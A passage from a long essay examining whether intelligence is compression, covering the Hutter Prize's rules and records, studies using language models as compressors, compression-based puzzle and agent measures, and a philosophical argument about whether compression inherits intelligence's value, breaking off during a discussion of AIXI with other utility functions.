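Hutter Prize contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia made on 3 March 2006. Each contestant submits a compressor that turns the file into a self-extracting archive, a program that recreates the file exactly when run. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive. Since the archive contains the decompressor, the score includes the size of the model, and a contestant gains nothing by hiding the text in the program.

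Each program may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on a single core of one of the organisers' test laptops. Entrants also have to publish their source code and wait at least 30 days for public comment, which can reveal possible errors. In the discussion of one entry, *Hutter Prize Entry "STARLIT" Open For Comments* (2021), the programmer Byron Knoll ran the code and noticed that the stated archive size seemed to cover only the compressed text, not the rest of the archive.

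The payout depends on the previous record L and the new size S:

award = €500,000 × (L − S) / L

An entry has to improve on the record by at least 1%, currently about 1.1 MB. The fund stays at €500,000 after each award, so the total payout has no fixed limit. If someone halved the record and then halved it again, they would receive €250,000 each time.

### Twenty years of records

The contest began with enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same file, and a fund of €50,000. In 2020 Hutter made the file, the fund and the computing limits about ten times larger. The sizes below come from the record table in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, because other pages about the prize give older or differently calculated figures.

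| Date | Programmer | Program | Total size (bytes) | Improvement | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **enwik8** | | | | | |
| March 2006 | Matt Mahoney | paq8f | 18,324,887 | starting point | none |
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | €1,614 |
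| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 4.17% | €2,085 |
| **enwik9** | | | | | |
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 v1.8 | 116,673,681 | starting point | none |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | €6,911 |
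| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | €7,950 |

The 2021 award is larger than the formula gives because it included a bonus for the time since the previous record, according to Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner*. The eight awards total €37,895. Programmers are still trying to win a ninth, and an August 2026 entry, *cmix-obias*, builds on the code of fx2-cmix.

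Progress has been steady but slow. The enwik8 archive shrank by 17% in eleven years, and the enwik9 archive by 5% between 2019 and 2024. Hutter expects improvements of at most about 1% a year for the next two decades.

The prize measures only compression, so these records don't show whether fx2-cmix is more intelligent than paq8f in any other respect. To find out, someone would have to give both programs a second kind of task and compare the results. At the start, Mahoney wrote that it was not known whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

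### How the winning programs work

A winning program first rewrites the text in a form that is easier to predict, then predicts it one bit at a time, and uses those predictions to encode it by arithmetic coding. Programmers regard the last step as solved, so entrants compete on the first two.

Many small predictors each use the text so far to estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1. One might use only the last three characters, another the current word and the one before it, and another what followed the last time the same long phrase appeared. A mixer then combines these probabilities. In logistic mixing, which *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) describes, the program converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies the result by that predictor's weight, adds up the products and converts the sum back to a probability.

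Suppose one predictor puts the probability of a 1 at 90%, another puts it at 60%, and each has a weight of 0.5. The converted values are 2.20 and 0.41, their weighted sum is 1.30, and the combined probability is about 79%. Both weights rise if the bit is a 1 and fall if it is a 0, and the more confident predictor's weight changes more. With a learning rate of 0.1, that weight would rise to about 0.55 or fall to about 0.33. The mixer repeats this for all eight billion bits of the file, so it keeps learning how much weight to give each predictor, and it can learn different weights for different circumstances. The decompressor makes the same adjustments as it recovers each bit, so the archive doesn't need to contain the final weights.

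Rewriting the text helps because the predictors learn as they go. If the program puts articles on similar subjects next to each other, it can use what it has just learned about one footballer to predict the article on the next, as long as it can restore the original order afterwards. *fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) lists a new article order among the four main changes behind the current record. Orav and Knoll also changed how the program handles Wikipedia's markup and its dictionary of common words, and added some simple language processing. According to *The Hutter Prize*, a 2026 talk by Alex Fraser of the Technical University of Munich, this processing involves identifying parts of speech, reducing words to their stems and recognising very common words such as "the".

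Some of this is knowledge of English, but programmers supplied much of it. Mahoney expected the opposite in 2006, arguing that contestants would find it easier to write programs that learn language from the data, because fifty years of coding such knowledge by hand had failed. The winning programs do learn most of their statistics from the file, but careful engineering by hand has continued to improve compression.

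### Formatting and a single file

Fraser complains that nobody knows how the winning programs win. They might be learning syntax, or meaning, or just formatting. About a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links, XML tags and other material that isn't ordinary prose. If a program used 20 MB of its archive for this material, encoding it 10% better would save 2 MB without any improvement on English sentences. That is more than fx2-cmix gained over its predecessor.

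The organisers answer that the other three quarters are still natural language, and that compressing it remains a hard problem for AI. They illustrate this with a passage about HTML and XML from which they have removed twelve words. A program that only matches strings could guess that "HTML" and "XML" belong before "documents", because they appear together earlier. Knowing English helps to fill in "represented" or "two", and an expert on markup languages could also supply "SGML". Understanding therefore saves some bits, but string matching can save others, and one can't tell from the size of the compressed file how many bits a program saved in each way.

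Fraser suspects that deep understanding doesn't save enough space under these rules to offset the code it requires. The score counts the code in both the compressor and the archive, so 100 KB of extra code has to save at least 200 KB, or 1.6 million bits. In the earlier example, identifying the murderer in a novel with ten suspects saved roughly three bits. The new code would have to make about half a million inferences that each save that much to offset its own size. This is possible in a billion characters, but a contestant can often save as much by putting the articles in a better order.

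The other complaint is that contestants may be fitting their programs to one file. The rules openly allow this, even if a winning program fails on every other input. Fraser thinks PAQ8, the older family of compressors that the winners build on, doesn't have this problem but that more recent entries probably do. For instance, he says contestants have removed code for compressing images, which would be useful in a general-purpose compressor.

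The prize counts the program's size, which limits how far contestants can tune a program to enwik9, because any fact about the file that they write into the program makes it larger. Hutter adds that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a program to it just means tailoring the program to human knowledge. But choosing the best order for a fixed set of articles is tailoring to human knowledge only in a loose sense.

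A hidden test file would be a more direct remedy. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro et al., 2026) describes a contest for general-purpose compressors and concludes that hidden tests and outside data matter for judging whether a program generalises. Hutter rejects hidden tests because the file could leak, or could closely resemble text that an entrant had already used for training. Mahoney also wants anyone to be able to check the results. These are good reasons for a contest with prize money, but without a hidden test the prize gives only weak evidence of generalisation, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

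### Models too large to pay for themselves

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen makes a more basic criticism. He accepts the theory behind the prize but argues that counting the size of the model shuts out modern AI, which improves by using huge models, huge amounts of text and a great deal of computing power. He writes that after twenty years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

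His main example is a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits for every byte of text it compresses. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. To recover that cost at 0.01 bits per byte, the model has to compress

8,000,000,000,000 / 0.01 = 800,000,000,000,000 bytes

of text, which is 800 TB, or 800,000 times the size of enwik9. On enwik9 itself, the larger model would save only 1.25 MB. If its size didn't count, that would be enough to win the prize and about €5,600. With its size included, the entry would be around nine thousand times as large as the current record.

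Hutter replies that a large network can avoid this penalty by starting untrained and using prequential coding, in which the decompressor repeats the training. He says large networks have achieved excellent results on enwik9 this way. He also suspects that some giant models look better than they are, because their training data may have included the test text.

The prize's sister contest, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, ranks programs on the same file and counts the decompressor, but sets no limits on time, memory or hardware and offers no prize money. In March 2026 the leader was Fabrice Bellard's nncp, at 107,261,318 bytes. It uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) then reached 105,388,353 bytes with a larger Transformer, which has 163 million parameters and keeps learning as it compresses. Weights that he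 trained in advance take up only 4.33 MB of the total. The program takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors, according to Downing's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (2026).

The benchmark lists fx2-cmix at 110,351,665 bytes, slightly less than the prize does, apparently because the benchmark leaves out the compressor. By that measure, tufazip's archive is about 4.5% smaller, but tufazip uses far more computing power than the prize allows. Gwern sees nncp's rise as showing what happens once the limits are relaxed. The later results only partly support him. Downing reports that a dozen hybrid compressors, none of which relies on a neural network alone, can beat tufazip's score. A gigabyte also seems to be too little text for a large network to show much of its advantage, which fits Gwern's complaint about the size of the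 file better than his complaint about the hardware.

Hutter defends the limits partly because they make the contest fairer. One of the most successful contestants had no computer with enough memory, and had to cycle seven or eight kilometres to use one that was still too small to test the whole file. Hutter wants to reward new algorithms, not whoever can afford the most hardware, and he thinks GPUs favour the kinds of algorithm that run well on them. But if much of current AI's capability comes from scale, as Gwern argues, a contest that holds scale fixed can't measure that contribution. The prize's slow progress is therefore poor evidence against the compression thesis, though its lack of influence doesn't support the thesis either.

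### Predicting tomorrow's Wikipedia

Gwern proposes to stop counting model size and to prevent cheating by testing models on text written after entrants submit them. Entrants would submit a finished model, and the organisers would later test how well it predicts the changes people make to Wikipedia over the following month or year, so nobody could memorise the answers. Every model would run with the same fixed amount of computing power, and the hardware could include modern AI chips.

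Each entrant would also see the current champion's prediction at every step, and would earn points only for improving on it. If the champion gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4, encoding that word takes two bits. An entrant who raises the probability to 1/2 needs only one bit and is credited with the bit saved, while one who copies the champion gains nothing. Gwern thinks this would make size less of an advantage, since a bigger model would be rewarded only for correcting mistakes the champion still makes.

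This contest would be a better test of whether good prediction goes with other abilities, because the most capable models could enter it. It would also keep entrants from fitting a program to one old file. But it would no longer reward a short theory over a long one. An entrant who found a simple rule for how articles change would tie with one who needed a terabyte of parameters to make the same predictions.

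## What language models used as compressors have shown

The Hutter Prize counts each program's size toward the compressed total, which rules out large language models. Several research groups have instead measured how well these models compress data without counting the model's size, and whether the models that compress better also do better at other tasks.

### Pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a model trained on text could compress other kinds of data. They used Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind had trained mainly on web pages, books and computer code. They tested it on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text from the Hutter Prize, pieces of photographs from ImageNet, and audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech.

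Chinchilla reads only text, so the researchers converted the images and speech into characters. They cut the photographs into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels and stored each patch as 2,048 bytes, one per pixel. They then halved every brightness value so that it matched one of the 128 ASCII characters. Halving loses one bit per pixel, which they stored uncompressed and counted in the total size. They processed the speech the same way, in chunks of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla predicted each chunk from its beginning, with no memory of earlier chunks, and an arithmetic coder used the predictions to encode the data as bits.

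The paper's abstract reports that the largest model, Chinchilla 70B, compressed the images to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures are worse in the paper's detailed results, at 48.0% and 21.0%, but it still ranks first. The table uses the detailed results. For LZMA2, PNG and FLAC, it shows the better of two results, one from compressing the whole dataset at once and one from compressing it in separate chunks.

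| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting model size | Images, counting model size | Speech, counting model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Small Transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% | 216.5% | 228.9% |
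| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 211.3% | 262.2% | 224.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% | 14,048.0% | 14,021.0% |

PNG and FLAC were weak baselines. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, compressed images slightly better than PNG and audio slightly better than FLAC. The text result should also count for less, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

Chinchilla can't have used much knowledge of the world to compress the speech. Each chunk lasts roughly a tenth of a second, too short for most words, so the model must have relied on regularities in the sound wave, such as the similarity of neighbouring values. Even these regularities are hard to find, since the small Transformer trained only on Wikipedia text more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. Chinchilla's predictions improved as it read further into each chunk, although its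 parameters stayed fixed. This is good evidence that a model trained to predict varied text can find patterns in unfamiliar data.

Counting the model's size reverses the ranking. Chinchilla 70B's 140 gigabytes of parameters bring the total to about 140 times the size of the data. The penalty would shrink with more data. Chinchilla saves about 0.105 gigabytes more than PNG on each gigabyte of images, so it would make up for its size after

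140 / 0.105 ≈ 1,300 gigabytes

of similar images. Against LZMA2 on text, the figure is about 950 gigabytes. With only one gigabyte to compress, the small Transformer is the best choice for text, at 17.7% with its size included. Delétang and colleagues found that every amount of data has a best size of model, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save.

Supporters of the compression thesis therefore have to decide whether to count the model's own size in the compressed total. If understanding is a short description, as Chaitin holds, the model is part of the description, and Chinchilla understands a gigabyte of photographs less well than gzip does. Leaving the model out gives a more believable ranking, but that ranking reflects how much a model has learned, regardless of how concisely the model stores it.

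Later researchers have improved on the image results by changing how the model receives the picture. *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that the method of Delétang and colleagues, using a model with seven billion parameters, is only slightly better than PNG, and adds visual prompts to improve it. *LUMI* (2026) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and attaches a small component that translates between pixels and the model. *WaveLLM* (2026) first splits the image into layers of coarse and fine detail, and is competitive with strong neural compressors built for images. These systems compress images better than Chinchilla but are weaker evidence of general ability, because engineers supplied some of the knowledge about pictures.

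### How predictable English is

The entropy of English is the average number of bits per character that an ideal predictor would need to encode it. From guessing experiments, Shannon estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 for a reader who has seen the previous hundred characters. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human guesser with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The model needed 0.709 bits per character on a million tokens of Wikipedia text in lower-case letters and spaces.

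LLaMA-7B had probably seen those articles in training, so the researchers also tried a book that Project Gutenberg released in May 2023, after the model came out. The figure rose to about 0.84 bits. Even this may be slightly too low, since Project Gutenberg mostly publishes old books and other copies could have been online.

Figures like these are upper limits on the entropy. A model with wrong probabilities uses extra bits, and nobody knows how many of the remaining bits are due to the model's errors and how many to the writer's freedom to choose the next word. Better models have lowered the limit. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, on extracts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The difference between these figures and LLMZip's doesn't measure progress, because the texts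 are different.

A model can compress its training text below the text's true entropy by memorising choices that no reader could have predicted. Badger and Neligeorge prove that training a model past this point makes it generalise worse. A very short code for training text can therefore be a sign of worse generalisation, and only results on unfamiliar text are useful evidence about intelligence.

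There may be no single figure for the entropy of English. Shannon thought that context beyond about a hundred characters would do little to improve prediction. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the code lengths of four models on web text with increasing amounts of preceding text. At a hundred characters, the code lengths were within Shannon's range, but they kept decreasing out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off. With more context, the models were almost certain of a larger share of the next tokens.

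The researchers also checked the text without a model by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. They found weak but real correlations across thousands of characters. Poetry took more bits per character than web text and did seem to level off. They can't tell whether this is due to poetry itself or to how much of it the models were trained on.

LLaMA-7B compressed text to 0.84 bits per character, below the upper limit of 1.3 that Cover and King obtained from human bettors, which suggests that it predicted text at least as well as people do. The comparison is only a rough one, because the model had a longer context than Shannon's readers and people can't report exact probabilities. Yet LLaMA-7B often failed at arithmetic and reasoning that most adults find easy, which is some evidence against the view that predicting text at a human level is enough for human-level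 intelligence.

### Bits per character and test scores

Huang and colleagues asked whether models that compress better also score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They compared 31 public models, with 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks in three areas. For each area they collected at least about 100 million characters of matching text: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. All of it dated from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, since a longer context makes compression easier.

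The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93. At −1, the models would lie exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as bits fell. Scores were typically 3.1 percentage points off the line, about as much as rewording the questions can change a score. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. Mixtral and Jamba, two models with unusual designs, also fitted the line for programming.

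Compression predicts a model's test scores better when the compressed text matches the subject of the test. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relation when they tried to predict mathematics scores from the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores from the compression of code. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. Bits per character therefore seem to measure competence in a particular subject more than a general ability that applies to every subject.

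Benchmark scores can also be misleading. The Qwen models did better at mathematics than their compression predicted, and Huang and colleagues found signs that the models' training data included some of the test questions. Leaving Qwen out when fitting the line for mathematics was reasonable, but it makes the fit look a little closer than it would with all the models included.

A bigger concern is that compression and test scores may share a cause. A developer who spends more on computing power and good data gets a model that compresses text better and answers questions better. The two would improve together even if neither helped the other, just as children's shoe sizes rise with their reading scores because both increase with age. Huang and colleagues compared finished models and didn't vary compression while holding size and training data fixed, so they couldn't rule this out.

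*Compression Hacking* (2025) offers some evidence that size alone is not the explanation. It measures instead how compactly a model arranges its internal representations of text. Ranking models by this measure gives almost the same order as ranking them by size, with a correlation of 0.935. But across different families of models, the measure's correlation with ability is only 0.445. If size predicts ability so poorly across families, it is unlikely to have produced Huang and colleagues' correlation of −0.93 by itself. The remaining explanation is the amount and quality of training data, which are harder to check because many developers don't publish them.

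In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming test on newer models but found no clear correlation between compression and test scores. Formatting was part of the problem, because some models that knew how to write a program returned an empty answer or a placeholder, while others had practised the format of the tests during training.

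Xuyang and colleagues therefore briefly trained every model on about 5,000 examples, solely so that it would answer in the right format. One model's empty answers fell from 136 to 1. They also used a wider range of programming tasks and languages, and measured compression on code from projects that began between May and November 2024. Scores were again clearly related to compression, but along a curve. The logarithm of the score rose linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.956 and about half the error of a straight-line fit to the score itself.

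On such a curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same amount. Suppose that saving 0.05 bits per character raises a model's score from 20% to 30%. Saving another 0.05 would raise it to 45%, compared with 40% on a straight line. A small gain in compression would therefore add more points to the score of a model that is already good. The curve has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, and the fit was worse for single tasks and for the database language SQL. It seems secure that better compression goes with higher scores when the tests are fair, but the exact shape of the relationship depends on the tests.

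In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) use a third measure, based on lossy rather than lossless compression. They treat training as a process in which a model keeps what helps it predict the next words and discards the rest. They estimate how much information the model's internal states carry about the text before a given point and about the text after it, then divide the second amount by the first. If the states carried 10 bits about what came before and 8 bits about what follows, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model had kept only information that helps predict what follows.

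Conklin and colleagues found that models first took in more information during training and then slowly discarded what they didn't need, though models with fewer than seven billion parameters had difficulty with the second step. Across six families of models, a higher ratio went with better scores on six benchmarks. This supports the idea that good lossy compression is close to what makes a model capable, where the losses that matter are those that affect prediction. It doesn't replicate Huang and colleagues' result, however, because they counted the bits needed to recover a text exactly, while Conklin and colleagues measured what a model discards.

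### Solving puzzles by compressing them

Correlations across trained models can't show that compression causes anything. Liao and Gu's CompressARC, which solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any earlier training, is closer to an experiment on causation because its only objective is to shorten a description.

To solve a puzzle, CompressARC looks for a short program that prints all the pairs of grids and may print anything in place of the missing answer. A program that used one rule for the known pairs and another for the last pair would be longer than one that used the same rule throughout. The shortest program should therefore print the right answer.

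Searching all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program in advance. The program contains a small neural network that turns random numbers into a probability for each colour in each cell. To print a particular puzzle, it must also specify which random numbers to use and how to correct the cells the network gets wrong. These correspond to the model and the residual in a two-part code. CompressARC estimates how many bits these two parts would take and makes 2,000 small adjustments to reduce the total.

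In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of a box depends on its direction from the centre (red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left). By the end, the random numbers carried information about where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, and most of the other parts of the code had shrunk to nothing. A person would describe the rule in much the same way. In some runs the code lost a part it needed, and CompressARC then usually failed.

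CompressARC scored 20% on the evaluation puzzles with two guesses per puzzle. It scored 34.75% on the easier training puzzles. Liao and Gu compare it with other systems, although some of the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

| System | Learned from | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, an ordinary image network | The puzzle being solved | 0.75% | Public evaluation |
| CompressARC | The puzzle being solved | 20% | Public evaluation |
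| Brute-force search through rules | Nothing | 40% | Private evaluation |
| HRM, a small reasoning network | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% | Public evaluation |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private evaluation |

The highest score in the table, o3's, dates from December 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken it. CompressARC is interesting because it starts with so little information. The fairest comparison is with the U-Net, which learned from the same information and solved almost nothing.

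Compression doesn't explain all of the difference. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference, and they gave it operations suited to shapes and directions. They used the training puzzles to guide this design. The brute-force search, whose rules also came from a programmer, scored twice as high without any learning.

The total that CompressARC minimises also leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, even though it adjusts them separately for every puzzle. Eight grids of the largest size, 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours, take about 24,000 bits to store without compression, and the weights would take more than three times that even at one bit each. The complete program is therefore longer than the puzzle it prints. CompressARC shows that pressure towards a short code can produce the right generalisation from two or three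 examples, but it does so without finding a short description of the puzzle.

### Measuring agents in bits

Language models increasingly work as agents that search for documents, run programs and check their own results. Bits per character measures only the language model within such an agent. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring the whole system by the length of the message it would need to reproduce a target, such as the answer to a question. A tool's value is then the number of bits it removes from that message.

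The scheme uses two kinds of message. If the target has to be exact, the sender encodes it with arithmetic coding as usual. If any of a range of results would do, the sender tries a list of random seeds, each of which makes the system produce a particular output, and sends the number of one that works. With 32 seeds, the number takes five bits, and one more bit indicates which kind of message is being sent. If no seed works, the sender encodes the target exactly.

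| Task | Change to the system | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written backwards | Adds a tool that reverses it | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Moves in online chess games | Rules out illegal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Hidden parts of proteins | Consults a related protein | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
| Proteins of a given family | Reports what is missing and repairs it | 402.99 per protein | 27.58 per protein |
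| Trivia-style questions | Supplies relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |

This measure shows progress even on tasks the system almost never completes. A tool that raises the chance of success from one in 2¹⁰⁰ to one in 2¹⁰ saves 90 bits, but a count of successes would show zero both times. Qin and Zhang also measured the effect of irrelevant documents, which saved an average of 2.95 bits per answer, compared with 18.29 for relevant ones. The irrelevant documents made the answer harder to predict for 24 of the 100 questions.

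The number of bits saved can be hard to interpret, as the protein-family result shows. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%, and a success takes about six bits with or without it. A failure takes over a thousand bits because the system has to spell out an entire protein, so almost all of the 375 bits saved come from avoiding failures. With a fallback that took fewer bits, the same feedback would have seemed much less valuable, even though the agent would have been just as capable.

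The measure also leaves out everything the sender and receiver share. A system that already contained the answers, like the giant table that troubled Dowe, would need almost no bits. The reversing tool saves three quarters of the bits on backward text, but few people would say that it makes a system much more intelligent. The chess result measures how well a system predicts the moves that people made on a website, including their blunders, so a system that always found the best move might score badly.

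Qin and Zhang accept that a score has meaning only for a particular task, set of tools, standard of accuracy and amount of computing. They demonstrate the effect of computing with short stories, which the receiver must reproduce in substance but not word for word. The sender transmits a summary and a seed. A story took 292.1 bits on average when the sender could try only one summary, 175.3 when it could try eight, and 127.5 when it could try 64. The model was the same throughout, so a system's score in bits partly measures how long it searched. The experiments were small, and Qin and Zhang offer them as a test of the method, not a ranking of agents.

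### Tests based on short programs

Text contains so many facts about people that a model can compress it well by learning many of them. Hernández-Orallo and others have long wanted tests that depend less on human knowledge, and number sequences are an obvious choice. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can continue sequences of increasing complexity and write formulas or programs that generate them. A model passes by finding a rule shorter than the sequence, which is Chaitin's standard for a theory.

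On binary sequences with a hidden rule, a forecasting model called Lag-Llama correctly predicted the last digit 70% of the time. Two others, TimeGPT-1 and Chronos, were right about half the time, no better than chance. General language models had to write the rules themselves. Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an OpenAI model did relatively well, but as the sequences became more complex, the models' formulas grew longer and less compressible. Sometimes a model wrote a program that printed the sequence instead of giving a rule for it.

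The researchers conclude that the models don't produce concise explanations of complex sequences. The growing length of the formulas alone doesn't establish this, because the shortest program for a more complex sequence is longer by definition, so a perfect compressor's formulas would grow too. Printing the sequence is a failure only if a shorter program exists, and no general method can determine whether one does, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general.

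The researchers get around this by estimating complexity from the output of a very large number of small programs. They use the estimate to pick out sequences with hidden rules, then judge the forecasting models against the same method. A method will naturally do well on sequences it has itself identified as simple. The models they name are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test illustrates what a pure test of compression would look like better than it measures how intelligent today's models are.

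### How strong a thesis the evidence supports

The second stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, is a problem for the claim that intelligence simply is compression. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been through this stage, because fine-tuned models are no longer general-purpose compressors: they predict how an assistant would reply rather than how an arbitrary text continues. Yet for most purposes the fine-tuned model is more capable than the base model, even though it compresses ordinary text less well.

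A supporter can answer that the first stage creates the intelligence and the second only makes it easier to use. Huang and colleagues report this as a common belief, and mention early evidence from LLaMA models that a base model's compression predicts how good it will be at mathematics after fine-tuning. Reasoning models are harder to explain this way, because they gain ability by writing out long chains of working before they answer, and bits per character on a fixed text does not measure that computation. None of the studies above tests whether the correlation holds for reasoning models.

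These experiments also cannot settle whether intelligence requires compression. Every language model in them compresses well because developers trained it to predict text. A capable system built in some other way might be a counterexample, but a sample of language models could not include one. LLaMA-7B predicts English very well but reasons poorly, which suggests that good compression is not sufficient for intelligence. Sutskever could reply that it does not predict well enough. Nobody knows the entropy of English, so nobody can say how much better a model's predictions would have to be.

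The evidence supports the weakest of the four claims, that better compression indicates greater intelligence. The claim holds best for base models compressing text they have not seen, from the subject in which their ability is being judged.

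## Whether the value of intelligence passes to compression

Suppose that further research established the compression thesis in its strongest form. Someone who already valued intelligence for its own sake could then argue as follows:

1. Intelligence is intrinsically good.
2. Intelligence is compression.
3. Therefore, compression is intrinsically good.

It would be convenient for a successionist if the value of intelligence passed to compression. Few people have thought that compression is good in itself, but many would say that intelligence, or something close to it, is. According to *Understanding*, a chapter for a handbook of epistemology, value theorists such as James Griffin count understanding among the few great goods of life, along with accomplishment, pleasure and deep personal relations.

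Understanding isn't quite the same as intelligence, however. A brilliant child who spent her whole life in a bare room would have a great ability to understand but would understand very little, and it isn't obvious that her unused ability would be worth anything. The argument may therefore be more persuasive if "understanding" replaces "intelligence". Its conclusion would then be about the short encodings a mind has found, not its ability to find them. Both versions depend heavily on what "is" means in the second line.

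### When value carries over

If intelligence and compression are the same property, the argument is valid, and compression has all the value of intelligence, even if the people who admire intelligence know nothing about compression. Similarly, water is H₂O, so whatever is true of the water in a glass is true of the H₂O in it, including its value to a thirsty person who knows no chemistry.

Looser connections don't have this effect. Suppose that the happy people in a village are exactly those who sleep well. Happiness may be good in itself, but it doesn't follow that sleep is, since sleep might be good only because it makes people happy. Even if Huang and colleagues had found a perfect correlation between compression and test scores, that would not have shown that compression has the value of whatever the tests measure. Nor would compression be valuable in itself just because it reliably measured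 intelligence, any more than an exam mark is valuable in itself because it measures knowledge.

The argument therefore works only if intelligence and compression are identical. The examples of the stenographer and the dogmatic agent undermine this claim more than any other, and the experiments with language models support only the much weaker claim that compression is a useful measure of intelligence, so the argument still lacks a premise it needs.

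### Moore on parts and wholes

A successionist could instead argue that compression is an essential part of intelligence, and that an essential part of something good must itself be good. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained why a part need not be good just because the whole is, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). His principle is that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts.

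Moore's main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thinks the combination of the awareness and the object has great value, though the object would have little or none if nobody were aware of it. Awareness alone does not explain the value either, because much of people's awareness of other things is worth very little.

Moore also distinguishes a part from a means. Heating a concert hall is a means to enjoying the music, and if people never felt the cold, they could enjoy it just as much without the heating. Hearing the music is part of the enjoyment, so the same enjoyment could not exist without it under any laws of nature. Yet he holds that a part, taken by itself, may have no more value than a means. Inferring that a part has value because the whole does is like concluding that because there are two stones, each stone is two. Something that has value merely "as a part"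 has no value of its own and only belongs to something that does.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle. If the value of a whole were always the sum of its parts' values, a successionist could argue that because goals and the ability to plan are worthless by themselves, any value that intelligence has must come from compression. Moore would answer that the value may belong to the combination. But even someone who rejects his principle can deny that the other parts are worthless. For example, anyone who thinks kindness is good in itself will think that at least some goals are too.

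### AIXI with other goals

In AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, one can see exactly which part compression supplies. The original agent maximises reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward with a utility function *u*, which gives a score to each possible history of actions and observations. The agent's beliefs ξ (xi) are a weighted mixture of hypotheses ν (nu) about its environment:

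ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν, summed over all hypotheses ν

The agent then follows the policy that maximizes the expected value of *u* under those beliefs. K(ν), the length of the shortest program for hypothesis ν, appears only in the formula for ξ. An engineer could therefore replace *u* with its opposite without changing ξ.

The main restriction on *u* is that it must be continuous, which means roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and pressing at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and at step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Continuity rules out goals like this one but still allows cruel or pointless goals.

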